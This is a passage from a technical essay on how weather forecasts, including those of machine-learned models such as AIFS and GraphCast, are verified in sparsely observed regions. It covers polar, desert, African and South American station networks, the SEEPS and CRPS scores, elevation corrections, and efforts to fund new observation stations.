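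Routine data checks could remove some of the worst errors at exposed stations. Haiden and colleagues explain that ECMWF rejects a European station's wind report if it differs from the forecast by 15 m/s or more, and its temperature report if it differs by 25 K or more. These limits are wide enough for most places, but on a gust-prone ridge the check could discard readings from a real storm, just as the WeatherReal checks at first rejected valid pressure readings from tropical storm Talim.

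Northern Norway is also one of the best-observed and mildest parts of the Arctic. All 12 stations are below 80 m, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly because they had enough observations and good exposure. Nearly all possible pairs of forecast and observation were available. The results may apply to other mountainous coasts, but they provide little evidence about the Greenland ice sheet or the frozen ocean.

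### Sea ice and Antarctica

Satellites can measure sea ice cover, so verifiers can check forecasts of the ice edge without stations. A common measure adds the area where the forecast has ice and the reference doesn't to the area where the reference has ice and the forecast doesn't. If a forecast wrongly puts ice over 100,000 square kilometres and misses ice over another 150,000, the error is 250,000 square kilometres, even though the forecast's total ice area is only 50,000 square kilometres too low.

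By this measure, the versions of AIFS that include sea ice did substantially better than the IFS at both poles from mid-June to mid-December 2023, especially around Antarctica. Hahner and colleagues used ECMWF's ocean reanalysis as the reference, and AIFS was trained on earlier years of the same reanalysis. That could give AIFS some advantage, but satellite and other observations strongly constrain the ice in this reanalysis, and the IFS forecasts also started from it. The test period also did not include February, when Antarctic sea ice is usually at its minimum.

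Air temperature over the ice is much harder to check. Including sea ice improved AIFS's surface temperature forecasts when measured on a global map, but made little difference at weather stations in the northern hemisphere. Those stations are mostly on land and far from the ice, so their data could hardly have confirmed or ruled out the improvement.

For Antarctica, ERA5 is often the only reference with complete coverage. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) compares temperatures south of 66.5°S in two-year runs of machine-learned models with ERA5. Without the paper's proposed corrections, GraphCast drifted too warm and Pangu-Weather had a distorted seasonal cycle. Aurora was too cold in winter with or without them. ERA5 is accurate enough to reveal faults as large as a distorted seasonal cycle. It is much less suitable for detecting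 a half-degree difference in accuracy between two three-day forecasts over the Antarctic plateau, where an analysis can retain the errors of the model that produced it.

The Year of Polar Prediction, an international campaign centred on 2017 to 2019, added balloon launches and brought together detailed measurements from a few polar sites. These sites measure clouds, radiation and heat exchange with the surface as well as the usual weather. The measurements are very useful for finding out why a model is wrong, for example because it produces too little cloud, but there are too few sites to estimate the model's average error over a whole polar region.

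### Desert stations

Most desert stations are in oases, in towns or at airfields. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and would need around 230 stations to meet GBON's 200 km standard.

A weather station in an oasis can be very unrepresentative of the surrounding desert, because irrigated plants cool the air by evaporation and make it more humid. Suppose an oasis fills 2% of a grid box and is 3 degrees cooler than the open desert in the afternoon. It lowers the box's average temperature by only 0.06 degrees, so a forecast that is right for the box appears almost 3 degrees too warm at the station. A local correction would fix the forecast for the oasis but make it 3 degrees too cold for the desert. Density weights don't help, because they would give this unrepresentative station more influence.

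Deserts also have large daily temperature ranges, so small timing errors have large effects. If the temperature follows a smooth daily curve and the forecast is one hour late, the RMSE over the day is

RMSE = 0.092 × daily range

With a range of 20 degrees, this delay gives an RMSE of 1.8 degrees, compared with 0.5 degrees on a coast with a range of 5 degrees. Day and night errors can also cancel in an average. A model that is 3 degrees too cool in the afternoon and 3 degrees too warm before dawn has no average error, but it badly underestimates both the heat and the cold. Separate day and night scores reveal this, and ECMWF already calculates them for temperature in Europe.

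The standard regional scores are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are in deserts. Haiden and colleagues report a single average error against weather balloons for Europe and North Africa combined. Europe has far more balloon stations than the northern Sahara, so a centre could rank first even if it forecast desert temperatures poorly.

Dust is an important part of desert weather, and a separate version of the IFS forecasts it, along with other particles, up to five days ahead. ECMWF compares these forecasts with measurements from AERONET, a network of ground instruments that point at the sun and measure how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the air. According to Haiden and colleagues, these and other routine checks confirm that the system consistently predicts Saharan dust episodes well. But AERONET's standard measurements need a clear view of the sun and cover the whole depth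 of the atmosphere, so a verifier can't use them to check the forecast visibility at a desert airport during a dust storm at night.

### Why SEEPS leaves out dry places

The rainfall score SEEPS excludes most desert stations, even when they report every day. Rodwell and colleagues use a station in a given month only if its chance of a dry day is between 0.10 and 0.85. The lower limit has no practical effect, because no station with trustworthy data is that wet, but the upper limit removes deserts and many places with dry summers.

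The reason is that the penalties depend on the local climate, and they become very large where rain is rare. Let *d* be the chance of a dry day, and let light rain be twice as common as heavy rain, as in the standard version of the score. If the forecast is dry, the penalties are

light rain falls: 0.5 / (1 − d)

heavy rain falls: 2 / (1 − d)

In any climate, these penalties give a forecaster who always predicts dry weather an average score of 1, which means no skill. In a desert, that whole average comes from a few rainy days. The variance of this forecaster's daily scores is 1.5 / (1 − d) − 1, which gives these results if days are independent.

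| Chance of a dry day | Penalty for missing heavy rain | Standard deviation of daily scores | Days needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 1.4 | 200 |
| 0.85 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5.4 | 2,900 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 12.2 | 14,900 |

In the driest case, a verifier would need about 41 years of daily reports. No rain would fall in 74% of 30-day months, and a forecaster who always predicts dry weather would get a perfect score of 0 in those months. A single day of heavy rain would raise the month's score to 6.7. A few stations like this could dominate a continent's average score.

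Limiting the penalty would instead make some forecasts with no skill appear to have considerable skill. For example, if the chance of a dry day were 0.95 and no penalty could exceed 13.3, a forecaster who never predicts rain would have an average score of 0.56 instead of 1.

Rodwell and colleagues also tested higher limits, measuring how clearly ECMWF's improvement from 1995 to 2008 stood out from the noise. Outside the tropics, the ratio of the yearly trend to the noise fell from 1.25 with the 0.85 limit to 1.10 with a limit of 0.90 and 0.95 with a limit of 0.95. In Europe, the ratio also fell by about a quarter. This is a good reason for the strict limit in a score that ECMWF uses to track its own progress. The loss is moderate, though, and someone interested in dry regions might accept it.

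In one of the paper's examples, a four-day rainfall forecast for 23 August 2008, the map of scores has no values for southern Iberia, northern Africa or Turkey. The forecast could have missed a storm there, or predicted one that never came, without any effect on the score. Stations in these regions may be included again in winter, when dry days are less likely there, so the area that the score covers also changes with the seasons.

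Rain in deserts is rare, but a single cloudburst can flood a dry valley. Rodwell and colleagues treat rain in such climates as effectively extreme weather, which suggests scoring it separately over many years instead of adding it to a daily average. A verifier could count hits, misses and false alarms for heavy-rain days at a group of stations with similar climates. Twenty stations with one heavy-rain day each per year would provide about 200 events in ten years, and satellite rainfall estimates could add cases from between the stations.

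## Africa and South America

Much of the rain in tropical Africa and South America falls in storms so small and brief that a sparse network of gauges misses them. Many gauges report once a day, some fail without anyone noticing, and many records never leave the country where they were collected.

### How many storms a gauge catches

Suppose gauges stand on a square grid with spacing *s*, and a circular storm of width *d* forms at random, rains without moving and dies. It wets a gauge only if its centre is within *d*/2 of one. If the storm is no wider than the spacing, the chance of that is the storm's area divided by the area of one grid square:

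chance = (π × d² / 4) / s²

A storm that travels a distance *L* wets a strip, which adds *d* × *L* to the wetted area. The formula then holds as long as the whole strip is no longer than the gauge spacing.

| Gauge spacing | Storm 20 km wide, stationary | Storm 20 km wide, travels 30 km | Storm 50 km wide, stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 13% | 37% | 79% |
| 100 km | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| 200 km | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

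Even a network that met GBON's 200 km standard would detect only about one in 127 of the smallest storms in the table. It would detect the large organised storm systems that bring most of the Sahel's rain much more reliably. A squall line 300 km long that moved 500 km would pass over three or four gauges on average, although they could not show where the heaviest rain fell.

Storms that miss a gauge make it hard to judge a forecast for the surrounding grid box, though they do not bias the gauge's long-term rainfall, because over time storms hit the gauge as often as they hit anywhere else in the box. A storm 10 km wide that drops 40 mm covers an eighth of a box 25 km across, so the box average is 5 mm. A gauge in the box records 40 mm one time in eight and nothing otherwise. A forecast of 5 mm is perfect for the box, but its RMSE at the gauge is about 13 mm, and it counts as a false alarm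 seven times out of eight.

Daily readings also hide errors in timing. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* that the IFS tends to start convection too early in the day. If it forecasts a four o'clock storm for noon, the forecast still counts as fully correct when checked against a gauge read once every morning.

Automatic gauges can record the timing, but they need maintenance. In *Detecting Blocked Rain Gauges for Reliable Weather Data* (van Deelen, 2026), a former member of the quality-control team at TAHMO, a network of low-cost African weather stations, describes frequent trouble with gauges blocked by things like dust and spiderwebs. A blocked gauge reports no rain, which is believable on most days. If a gauge is blocked on a quarter of rainy days, a perfect forecast has a critical success index of 0.75 instead of 1.

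Blocked gauges are also very common in the Oklahoma Mesonet, an American state network, but its staff install gauges in pairs and compare their readings with weather radar. Most African networks have no radar for comparison, and repairs take longer. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) tests ways of finding faulty gauges, but only 23 TAHMO stations in Kenya had rainfall records complete enough for all the methods.

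### West African gauges and the climatological forecast

The most thorough test of rainfall forecasts against African gauges is now fairly old. In *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017) scored ensembles from nine forecasting centres over the 2007 to 2014 rainy seasons in northern tropical Africa. An ensemble is a set of forecasts with small differences in the starting state or the model.

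Many stations in the region do not share their data internationally, so the researchers used a collection that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had built through long cooperation with African weather services. It had daily rainfall from 960 stations, but only 132 were inside the study area and had at least 80% of their observations in every season. These 132 stations supplied about 21,000 daily totals per season.

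The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's probabilities were from what happened. For a single forecast value, it is the size of the error. If a forecaster gives equal chances of 0 and 10 mm, the CRPS is 2.5 mm whichever occurs. A forecaster who picks one of the two values and is right half the time averages 5 mm, so forecasters score better when they report their uncertainty honestly.

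Vogel and colleagues compared the ensembles with a climatological forecast made from each station's rainfall on the same date, and up to two days either side, in the previous 30 years. The results below are for ECMWF's ensemble, before and after a statistical correction trained on the previous 20 days of observations in each region.

| Mean CRPS for one-day rainfall (mm) | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
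|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 4.50 | 2.63 | 6.99 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 3.71 | 2.07 | 5.20 |
| Climatology | 3.75 | 2.08 | 5.28 |

The uncorrected forecasts were 20 to 32% worse than climatology, and the corrected ones were at most 1.5% better. The other centres' uncorrected ensembles also did worse than climatology. Adding up rain over five days, which makes the exact timing of storms less important, barely helped.

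The ensemble's forecasts were much too wet. On the Guinea Coast, 56% of the gauge readings were below the driest of ECMWF's 52 forecasts. Some of this comes from comparing a gauge with a grid box, since it rains more often somewhere in a box than at one point. But the uncorrected forecasts were also worse than climatology when Vogel and colleagues used satellite rainfall averaged over areas of 5° by 2°, where that mismatch almost disappears. The satellite data were slightly too dry, which makes a wet model look worse, but such a small bias can't explain why the ensemble's CRPS was two to four times climatology's. Over these large areas, the corrected forecasts beat climatology by 6 to 11%. The forecasts therefore contained some information about where rain was likely, but very little about which town would get it.

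Vogel and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how global models represent convection, because the models' grids are too coarse to simulate individual storms. They cite a 2006 field campaign that added balloon launches over West Africa. The extra data improved the forecasts' starting state, but the benefit was gone after 24 hours.

The size of the shortfall also depends on which countries supply gauges. The uncorrected ensemble is 29% worse than climatology when all three regions are pooled, a figure weighted toward the Guinea Coast, which supplied more than half the observations. The shortfall would be 20% with gauges from the West Sahel alone and 32% with gauges from the Guinea Coast alone. The ensemble is worse than climatology in each case, but a new model that was 5% better than an old one could easily appear better or worse than it if the two were tested on different countries'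 gauges.

Climatology may also be too weak a baseline. In *Statistical forecasts for the occurrence of precipitation outperform global models* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2021), a simple regression on observations from the preceding days predicted whether it would rain in West Africa better than the global ensembles did, whether or not the ensembles were corrected. The regression's skill came mainly from storm systems and atmospheric waves that travel westwards across the region, so rain in one place gives some warning of rain further west.

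### Machine-learned forecasts over Africa

More recent evaluations mostly use satellite rainfall as the reference, because it covers the whole continent. Cooper and colleagues scored forecasts for East Africa from June 2023 to June 2024. For daily totals, the uncorrected IFS ensemble outperformed climatology for only the first two to three days, which is better than the West African result but still poor. Corrected forecasts outperformed climatology for the full seven days.

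The study compared several corrected systems. One used a neural network to turn the IFS ensemble into 1,000 possible rainfall maps, and the Kenyan and Ethiopian weather services helped test it. Another applied a statistical correction to GraphCast. The corrected GraphCast had a slightly better average over the whole area, largely because of its results in the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. The corrected IFS did better in the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda.

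About 54% of the grid boxes in the regional average are ocean or places with little rain, by the study's classification. A Kenyan forecaster who chose a model by that average would therefore have picked the less accurate one for Kenya. The differences were small, though, and a few weather systems could have produced some of them. The models' ranking over the Indian Ocean changed in a second test year.

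Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, covered the whole continent. They applied the same statistical correction to the IFS and to three Google DeepMind models, GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, and scored all four against three rainfall datasets that combine satellite and gauge data. For GraphCast and FGN, the median improvement over the IFS was about 5%, counting only grid boxes where the difference was statistically significant. Leaving out the other boxes tends to exaggerate the typical gain, because large differences are more likely to be significant than small ones.

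The results depended considerably on the dataset. When Nath and colleagues averaged over all of Africa, the machine-learned models were clearly better than the IFS on one dataset and about level with it on another. On the third, CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology. Nearly all of this disagreement came from dry areas. CHIRPS always has zero rain where the long-term average is zero, so GraphCast may have scored well there by forecasting no rain. Another possible explanation is that the other models produce too much drizzle. Nath and colleagues conclude that only station data from the dry areas could settle the matter.

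In wet areas, the machine-learned models beat the IFS on all three datasets, so that result is much more reliable. From October to May, their lead was largest in eastern and southern Africa, typically 7 to 10%. From June to September, it was more than 15% around Cameroon and Gabon in one-day forecasts, but fell to between 2 and 5% at longer lead times. In the Congo basin, it was only 3 to 5% in every season. In dry areas above 2,000 m, the IFS did better on two of the datasets, perhaps because of its finer grid.

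These datasets still depend on national gauges. One uses the daily reports that countries exchange, and its estimates are worse where few stations report. If a country stopped sharing its data, the scores for forecasts there could change even if the forecasts did not.

A Kenyan team has tested GraphCast against measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre where the team ran the model, reports that errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice those typical of Europe. Ciira wa Maina, who leads the team, says the errors arise because the ERA5 training data miss local African weather patterns.

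That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Climate alone can double a rainfall error. In the West African study, the CRPS of climatology, which involves no forecast model, was two and a half times as large on the Guinea Coast as in the East Sahel. The temperature result is more striking, since errors in degrees are often smaller in the tropics, but instrument faults and differences in elevation could still account for part of it.

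Forecasters predict the next few hours with nowcasts, which are based mainly on the latest observations. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) presents Global MetNet, a Google model that forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead. Most of Africa has no ground radar, so the researchers tested the model there against a radar on a satellite, which passes over a given place only about every two and a half days. Global MetNet had a higher critical success index than the IFS in Africa, Brazil, India and the United States. On 24 April 2024, the IFS almost completely missed a severe storm in West Africa that Global MetNet forecast well.

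Agrawal and colleagues had trained Global MetNet on the same satellite radar data and tuned its rain thresholds to maximise the score, so they also compared it with IFS forecasts that they had corrected using the radar data. Global MetNet still did better, though its lead for drizzle had shrunk by hour 12. They say that the model effectively closes the accuracy gap between the global north and south, but they are comparing Global MetNet in the south with the IFS in the north. A forecaster in Lagos may now have nowcasts as good as those the IFS provides in Europe, which is a real gain, but the gap has closed only if the same system does equally well in both places.

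### South America

South America's stations are densest in southern Brazil, Uruguay, northern Argentina and central Chile, and along much of the coast. The Amazon has few stations, mostly in riverside towns, and Andean stations are often in valleys. A continental score therefore most strongly reflects forecast accuracy in the south, where cold fronts bring much of the weather and forecasting resembles that in Europe or the United States.

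*Prithvi-Precip* (2026) describes a machine-learned rainfall model that can start from a reanalysis, with or without recent satellite observations. Its forecasts were less accurate when checked against Brazil's hourly gauges than they were in the mid-latitudes. The paper gives two likely reasons, that the gauges represent the model's grid boxes poorly and that tropical rain is harder to predict. Adding satellite observations helped more in Brazil than in the United States, which suggests that the reanalysis was a poorer starting point in Brazil. But most Brazilian gauges are in the south and east, so a national average shows little about forecast accuracy in the Amazon.

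*Evaluating rainfall forecasts in Ecuador* (Wong, 2025) shows how few of a country's weather stations may be usable for verifying forecasts. Iza Wong, of Ecuador's weather service, began with 821 manual stations that had records from between 1980 and 2024. Only 216 had at least half their data, and she used 30 to test forecasts for 2023 and 2024.

Thirty stations in a country the size of Ecuador is about one per 8,500 square kilometres, far denser than GBON requires. But Ecuador includes a Pacific coast, high mountains and part of the Amazon, so an even split would leave ten stations for each region. Two years of complete records from 30 stations would contain about 220 cases above the 99th percentile of daily rainfall, or roughly 70 per region, and one storm could account for several of them. That is enough to detect a large difference in how well models forecast heavy rain, but not a small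 one.

Versions of AIFS had the best scores overall, especially two experimental ones trained on rainfall datasets based partly on satellite data. GraphCast had the lowest equitable threat score on the coast. All the models forecast extreme rain poorly. The physics-based ones represented its location and intensity better, but they forecast too much rain in total. The best model for a farmer deciding when to plant may therefore be unsuitable for flood warnings.

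### Stations above or below the model's surface

In the Andes, a model's smoothed surface can be hundreds of metres above a valley station or below one on a ridge. Air usually gets colder with height, by about 6.5 K per km on average, so a common correction for temperature is

corrected forecast = forecast + 6.5 × (model elevation − station elevation) / 1,000

with elevations in metres. Suppose a town is at 2,500 m and the model's surface there is at 3,000 m. The correction is 6.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 K. A forecast of 11.0 °C becomes 14.25 °C, and if the station reports 14.0 °C, the error falls from 3 degrees to a quarter of a degree.

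Without the correction, a useful forecast can look worthless. If the forecast's other errors have an RMSE of 2 K, the mismatch raises the total to 3.8 K. Near the equator, where temperature might vary by only 1 K around its average for the date, a steady error of 3.25 K lowers the skill by 3.25², or more than 10. Skill can't exceed 1, so the forecast would appear far worse than climatology, although its only fault might be the height of the model's surface.

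However, 6.5 K per km is an average. On a dry, sunny afternoon the rate can be close to 10 K per km, and the correction would be too small by up to 1.75 K. On a clear night, cold air drains into valleys and can make them colder than the slopes above. If the town were 2 K colder than the air at the model's surface, an otherwise perfect forecast would be 2 K too warm without the correction and 5.25 K too warm with it. A verifier with local observations can estimate a separate rate for each season and time of day, but where stations are scarce, the standard value is often the only option.

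Rainfall has no comparable correction, because a slope that faces the wind can be much wetter than the valley behind it at the same elevation. Satellites don't solve the problem either. Iza Wong found that a leading satellite product was most accurate in Ecuador's lowlands and less accurate above 2,400 m.

### What it costs a weather service

National weather services can now get global forecasts cheaply or free, but they still have to decide how far to trust them. *Aardvark weather* (2024), an early account of the Aardvark system, notes that some services in West Africa and the Pacific rely entirely on uncorrected ECMWF forecasts. If rainfall forecasts there are still as poor as they were in 2014, a service that passed them on unchanged would do worse than one that based its forecasts on its own past records. Correcting the forecasts would fix most of this problem, but the service would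 need observations to work out the correction.

Setting a warning threshold requires even more data. Suppose a service wants to warn people of days with more than 50 mm of rain, which occur once a year at a given place. If the model underestimates heavy rain, a forecast of 30 mm may be as rare as a gauge reading of 50 mm, and the service should then issue its warning at 30 mm. Three years of records from one gauge would include three such days, so the share correctly forecast could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Twenty gauges in a similar climate would provide 60 cases over the same period. If half were correctly forecast, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, assuming independent cases.

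Satellite data can replace some of the missing gauges, but not safely for the heaviest rain. Cooper and colleagues trained a neural network on satellite rainfall to correct IFS forecasts. It improved the forecasts overall, but above about 80 mm a day the corrected forecasts underestimated rain more than the uncorrected ones did. A service that based its flood warnings on the corrected forecasts without checking them could miss the worst days.

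The choice of model also needs repeated checks. Nath and colleagues point out that a change to the IFS can make some machine-learned models less accurate, even if those models have not changed, because they start from ECMWF's analysis. Developers also keep retraining their models on recent years, which leaves fewer years for a fair test. Nath and colleagues therefore want weather services to verify forecasts as they arrive. Free software such as Sheerwater, a library for comparing forecasts with station and satellite data that focuses on Africa, makes the calculations easier, but the stations still need maintenance.

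Many services can't easily afford this. The New Statesman's *Ghana must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026) reports that Ghana's weather agency took in 77.4 million cedis and spent 3.9 million more than that on its operations. At the opening of a new facility for the agency, a senior official warned that AI can improve forecasts but can't create observations.

Poor forecasts can lead to deaths, although it is hard to say how many better verification would prevent. On Lake Victoria, storms, wind and waves capsize boats and kill thousands of people each year, according to Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks* (2025). The lake has long had too few stations, and forecasts for people on the water have often been vague and wrong. Without enough stations near the lake, forecasters also have trouble telling which warnings were wrong and what to change.

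### Whether global scores are still a fair guide

A service without the data to run its own tests has a reasonable case for choosing a model by its global scores. The physics of the atmosphere is the same everywhere, and a better model often improves forecasts in many places at once. ECMWF's ensemble, which was the best in the world in the years Vogel and colleagues studied, was usually also the best of the nine in West Africa once they had corrected it. AIFS does very well in global tests and came first in Ecuador. Machine-learned models have overtaken the IFS on many global measures and also beat it in the wet parts of Africa on all three rainfall datasets. Aardvark did even better against the IFS at West African stations than its global results would suggest.

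The exceptions mostly involve GraphCast, which did worse than its average in populated East Africa and on Ecuador's coast. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) adds a third case. Despite GraphCast's strong global record, the IFS was better at forecasting the height of the 500 hPa surface over southern Brazil in winter, from day two to day seven. This is the weakest of the three cases because the paper used the IFS's own analysis as the reference, which favours the IFS. The other two are more convincing, but the East African differences were small and the Ecuadorian test had few stations.

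Global scores are therefore a sensible basis for a first choice when one model leads by a wide margin. They are much less useful when the margin is a few per cent, since differences between regions are often larger than that. They also don't show whether the best model is good enough for a service to use. In West Africa, Vogel and colleagues needed local gauges to find that the leading ensemble was worse than climatology until they corrected it.

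## Adding observations for verification

New observations would allow tests like the West African one by Vogel and colleagues in more places. How much a new source helps depends on whether it reaches empty regions, how large its errors are, whether they are independent of the forecast's errors, and whether the source will last. For example, a station that closes after three years can't be used in the SEEPS score, which needs about five years of records.

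### New official stations

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) gives grants mostly to least developed countries and small island states. In its readiness phase, an experienced weather service, such as Finland's or Nigeria's, helps a country work out which GBON stations it lacks. The investment phase pays for building and repairing stations, training staff and connecting the stations to the international network. A later compliance phase is meant to help with running costs.

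By April 2026, SOFF had pledges of $152.5 million from 12 donors and had approved $126 million for investment in 23 countries. The number of countries had risen to 26 by July, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026). Much less has been spent. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that donors had paid in $133.4 million by the end of 2025. The fund had passed $88.7 million of this to the agencies that run its projects, which had spent $42.2 million.

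Spending is also a poor guide to the number of working stations. About 69% of programme costs were transfers and grants, which an agency can presumably record as spent once it hands the money to a partner. The agency in charge in Kiribati reported spending all of its $9.5 million, while the one in Mozambique had spent 6% of its $5.2 million.

Few of the new stations have started reporting. A SOFF project raised the number of compliant stations in Rwanda from one to four. In Cabo Verde, two of four planned stations have sent data to the global network since June 2026, according to Inforpress' *Two weather stations in Cabo Verde are now transmitting real-time data* (2026). In Kiribati, an $11.1 million project is installing nine surface stations and two balloon stations, at an average of about $1 million each, although balloon stations cost much more than surface ones. SOFF says delays come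 mainly from buying and installing equipment. In July 2026, nearly 90% of the observations that GBON requires were still missing across 77 least developed countries and small island states.

SOFF's stations reach sparsely observed regions, and their instruments should meet WMO's standards. But only 7% of the investment money goes to Latin America and the Caribbean, so most of the gaps in the Amazon and the Andes will remain. The stations' reports are independent enough to check forecasts a few days ahead, because a report made on Thursday cannot have influenced a forecast made on Monday. A persistent instrument fault could still affect both the report and the forecast. The reports are much weaker evidence for checking an analysis, which will usually have used them.

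The biggest doubt about added observations is whether they will last. According to Eos, Africa has less than a third of the weather stations it once had, partly because of conflict. In the UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3 Research and systematic observation* (2026), negotiators at the COP31 climate conference noted threats to long-term records, particularly those from in-situ networks, and declining support for them. Pardikar (2026) reports in *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* that the United States owes WMO more than $36 million for 2025 and 2026.

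SOFF hopes to raise $200 million through a bond by the end of 2026, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. Investors would provide the money upfront, and donors would repay them over many years. Even this is small compared with the roughly €3 to 3.5 billion that European countries spend each year on satellite-based Earth observation, weather and climate infrastructure, according to Bormann and colleagues.

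### ECMWF's simulated stations

ECMWF ran experiments with simulated stations to estimate how much the missing stations would improve forecasts. According to WMO's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* (2025), forecast uncertainty fell by more than 30% over Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific. ECMWF's own system estimated this uncertainty, and nobody compared the forecasts with independent observations to check whether their errors had become smaller.

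ECMWF's *Impact experiments support initiative for more weather observations* describes eight scenarios, which combined simulated surface stations, balloon stations and marine instruments in different groups of countries. ECMWF took the values for the simulated stations from its operational analysis and assimilated them with the real observations. It compared the results for June 2023 with a control run that had no simulated stations.

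ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* describes how the centre estimates the uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble of slightly different analyses. Bowler and colleagues' correction relies on the same kind of spread. If adding the simulated stations makes the analyses differ less from one another, the estimated uncertainty has fallen.

The simplest case, with a single observation, shows what determines the size of the reduction. If *B* and *R* are the error variances of the background and the observation, then

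analysis error variance = B × R / (B + R)

If the background and a barometer each have an error standard deviation of 1 hPa, combining them halves the error variance and reduces the standard deviation by 29%, to 0.71 hPa. The formula uses the barometer's assumed error but not its reading. A barometer that always read 5 hPa too low would therefore give the same calculated reduction, although it would make the analysis worse.

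Simulated observations come from an analysis, so they add no new information about the weather. If the analysed pressure is 1 hPa too low over the Congo basin, the simulated barometer readings there will be too low as well. For this reason, Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, call results from simulated observations a theoretical estimate.

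The method predicts quite accurately how real data affect the spread of the ensemble. Healy and colleagues compared real and simulated measurements from COSMIC-2, a group of satellites that measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals. Both reduced the spread of 12-hour temperature forecasts by similar amounts, but only the real measurements improved the estimate of the atmosphere. This is good evidence for the method, but it is weaker for stations in countries that struggle to maintain and calibrate their instruments, because a barometer with a large, uncorrected fault would not produce the predicted gain.

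The largest reductions were in places with few observations because each added observation reduces the error by less than the one before. If the background and every observation have an error of 1 and the errors are independent, the analysis error with *n* observations is 1/√(1 + n). The first observation reduces the error by 29%, but the eleventh reduces it by only 4%. SOFF cites ECMWF experiments in which a single balloon had a far greater effect over the Pacific than over Europe.

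Descriptions of the African result differ. WMO reports a reduction of more than 30% "over Africa", but ECMWF's *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026) gives the same figure for "parts of Africa". ECMWF's wording is more plausible, since the reductions were largest where the simulated stations were densest. SOFF's annual report describes the result as a reduction in forecast errors, which the experiments did not measure.

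The results are clearest for the analysis and the first 12 hours of the forecast. Healy and colleagues warn that the method is not ideal for longer forecasts and doesn't show how new observations would improve forecasts of a particular storm. SOFF has approved further work on forecasts one to five days ahead, tropical cyclones and machine-learned models. According to Bormann and colleagues, the only way to be certain of an observation's value is to make the observation and measure its effect on forecasts.

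A real improvement in forecasts might not appear in their scores. When a centre checks its short forecasts against its own analysis, the measured mean square error is the true one multiplied by the weight that the analysis gives to observations. Suppose new stations reduce the forecast's true root mean square error from 2.0 to 1.5 K and raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.8. The measured root mean square error then more than doubles, from 0.63 to 1.34 K, even though the forecast has improved. Healy and colleagues confirm that new observations often raise the measured error in this way.

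Using the operational analysis as the reference can exaggerate the benefit of the observations that went into it. In one experiment, ECMWF removed all non-satellite observations, including those from stations, balloons and aircraft. The error of 12-hour wind forecasts about 12 km above the northern extratropics rose by 40% when measured against the operational analysis, which had used those observations, but by only about 10% when measured against balloon data. Showing that SOFF's stations have improved forecasts will therefore require observations as the reference, preferably from before and after the stations opened.

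New stations would also make the analysis a better reference. The measured RMSE of a forecast can't differ from its true RMSE by more than the RMSE of the analysis. If stations reduced the analysis RMSE from 1.5 to 1.05 K, the largest possible error in the measured RMSE would also shrink by 0.45 K.

### Low-cost stations in Africa

The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a non-profit organisation, runs its own network of low-cost stations. In its tenth year, it had more than 600 stations in more than 20 countries, according to Meteorological Technology International (2024). If 600 stations were spread evenly over sub-Saharan Africa, they would be about 200 km apart, the spacing that GBON requires. But the stations are clustered, so many areas still have none.

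TAHMO's stations have no moving parts and send their data over the mobile phone network. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, reports that scientists and national weather services get the data free, while companies pay. Most of the stations measure every five minutes, often enough to show forecast timing errors that daily readings cannot show.

The errors in TAHMO's observations are harder to judge. Its quality control is less strict than the Oklahoma Mesonet's, according to *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, and it has problems besides blocked rain gauges. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026), a study of power supplies for remote African communities, used wind data from a TAHMO station near Timbila in Kenya. The station's average wind speed in 2018 was 0.86 m/s, while a reanalysis gave 2.23 m/s for a height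 of 2 m.

TAHMO's sensors commonly stand 2 m above the ground, but the Timbila data did not include the sensor's height. If it was 2 m, height can't explain the difference, and the more likely causes are trees or buildings that shelter the sensor, a fault, or an error in the reanalysis. A forecast that agreed with the reanalysis would appear 1.4 m/s too strong on average when compared with this station, and that difference is larger than the station's average wind speed. A verifier would need to visit the site, or at least see photographs of it, before concluding that the forecast was wrong.

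Averaging readings from many cheap stations reduces random errors but not errors the stations share. Suppose each sensor has a random error of 1.5 m/s and all of them read 0.5 m/s too low because they are close to the ground. One station has an RMSE of 1.58 m/s, and the average of 25 has an RMSE of 0.58 m/s. Adding more stations would never bring the RMSE below 0.5 m/s. Since TAHMO uses one type of sensor across its network, a few comparisons with high-quality instruments would help more than a few extra stations.

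TAHMO's data could be particularly useful for verification where forecasting centres don't assimilate them, because the analysis would then be independent of the data used to check the forecasts. The network has operated for ten years, which is a good sign that it will last, although it still depends on grants, data sales and the cooperation of each country.

### Denser networks in rich countries

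Most volunteers' weather stations are in places that already have good coverage, as the commercial WeatherReal set illustrates. They can show how temperature varies across a city or where a thunderstorm hit, but they add little information about how accurate forecasts are elsewhere.

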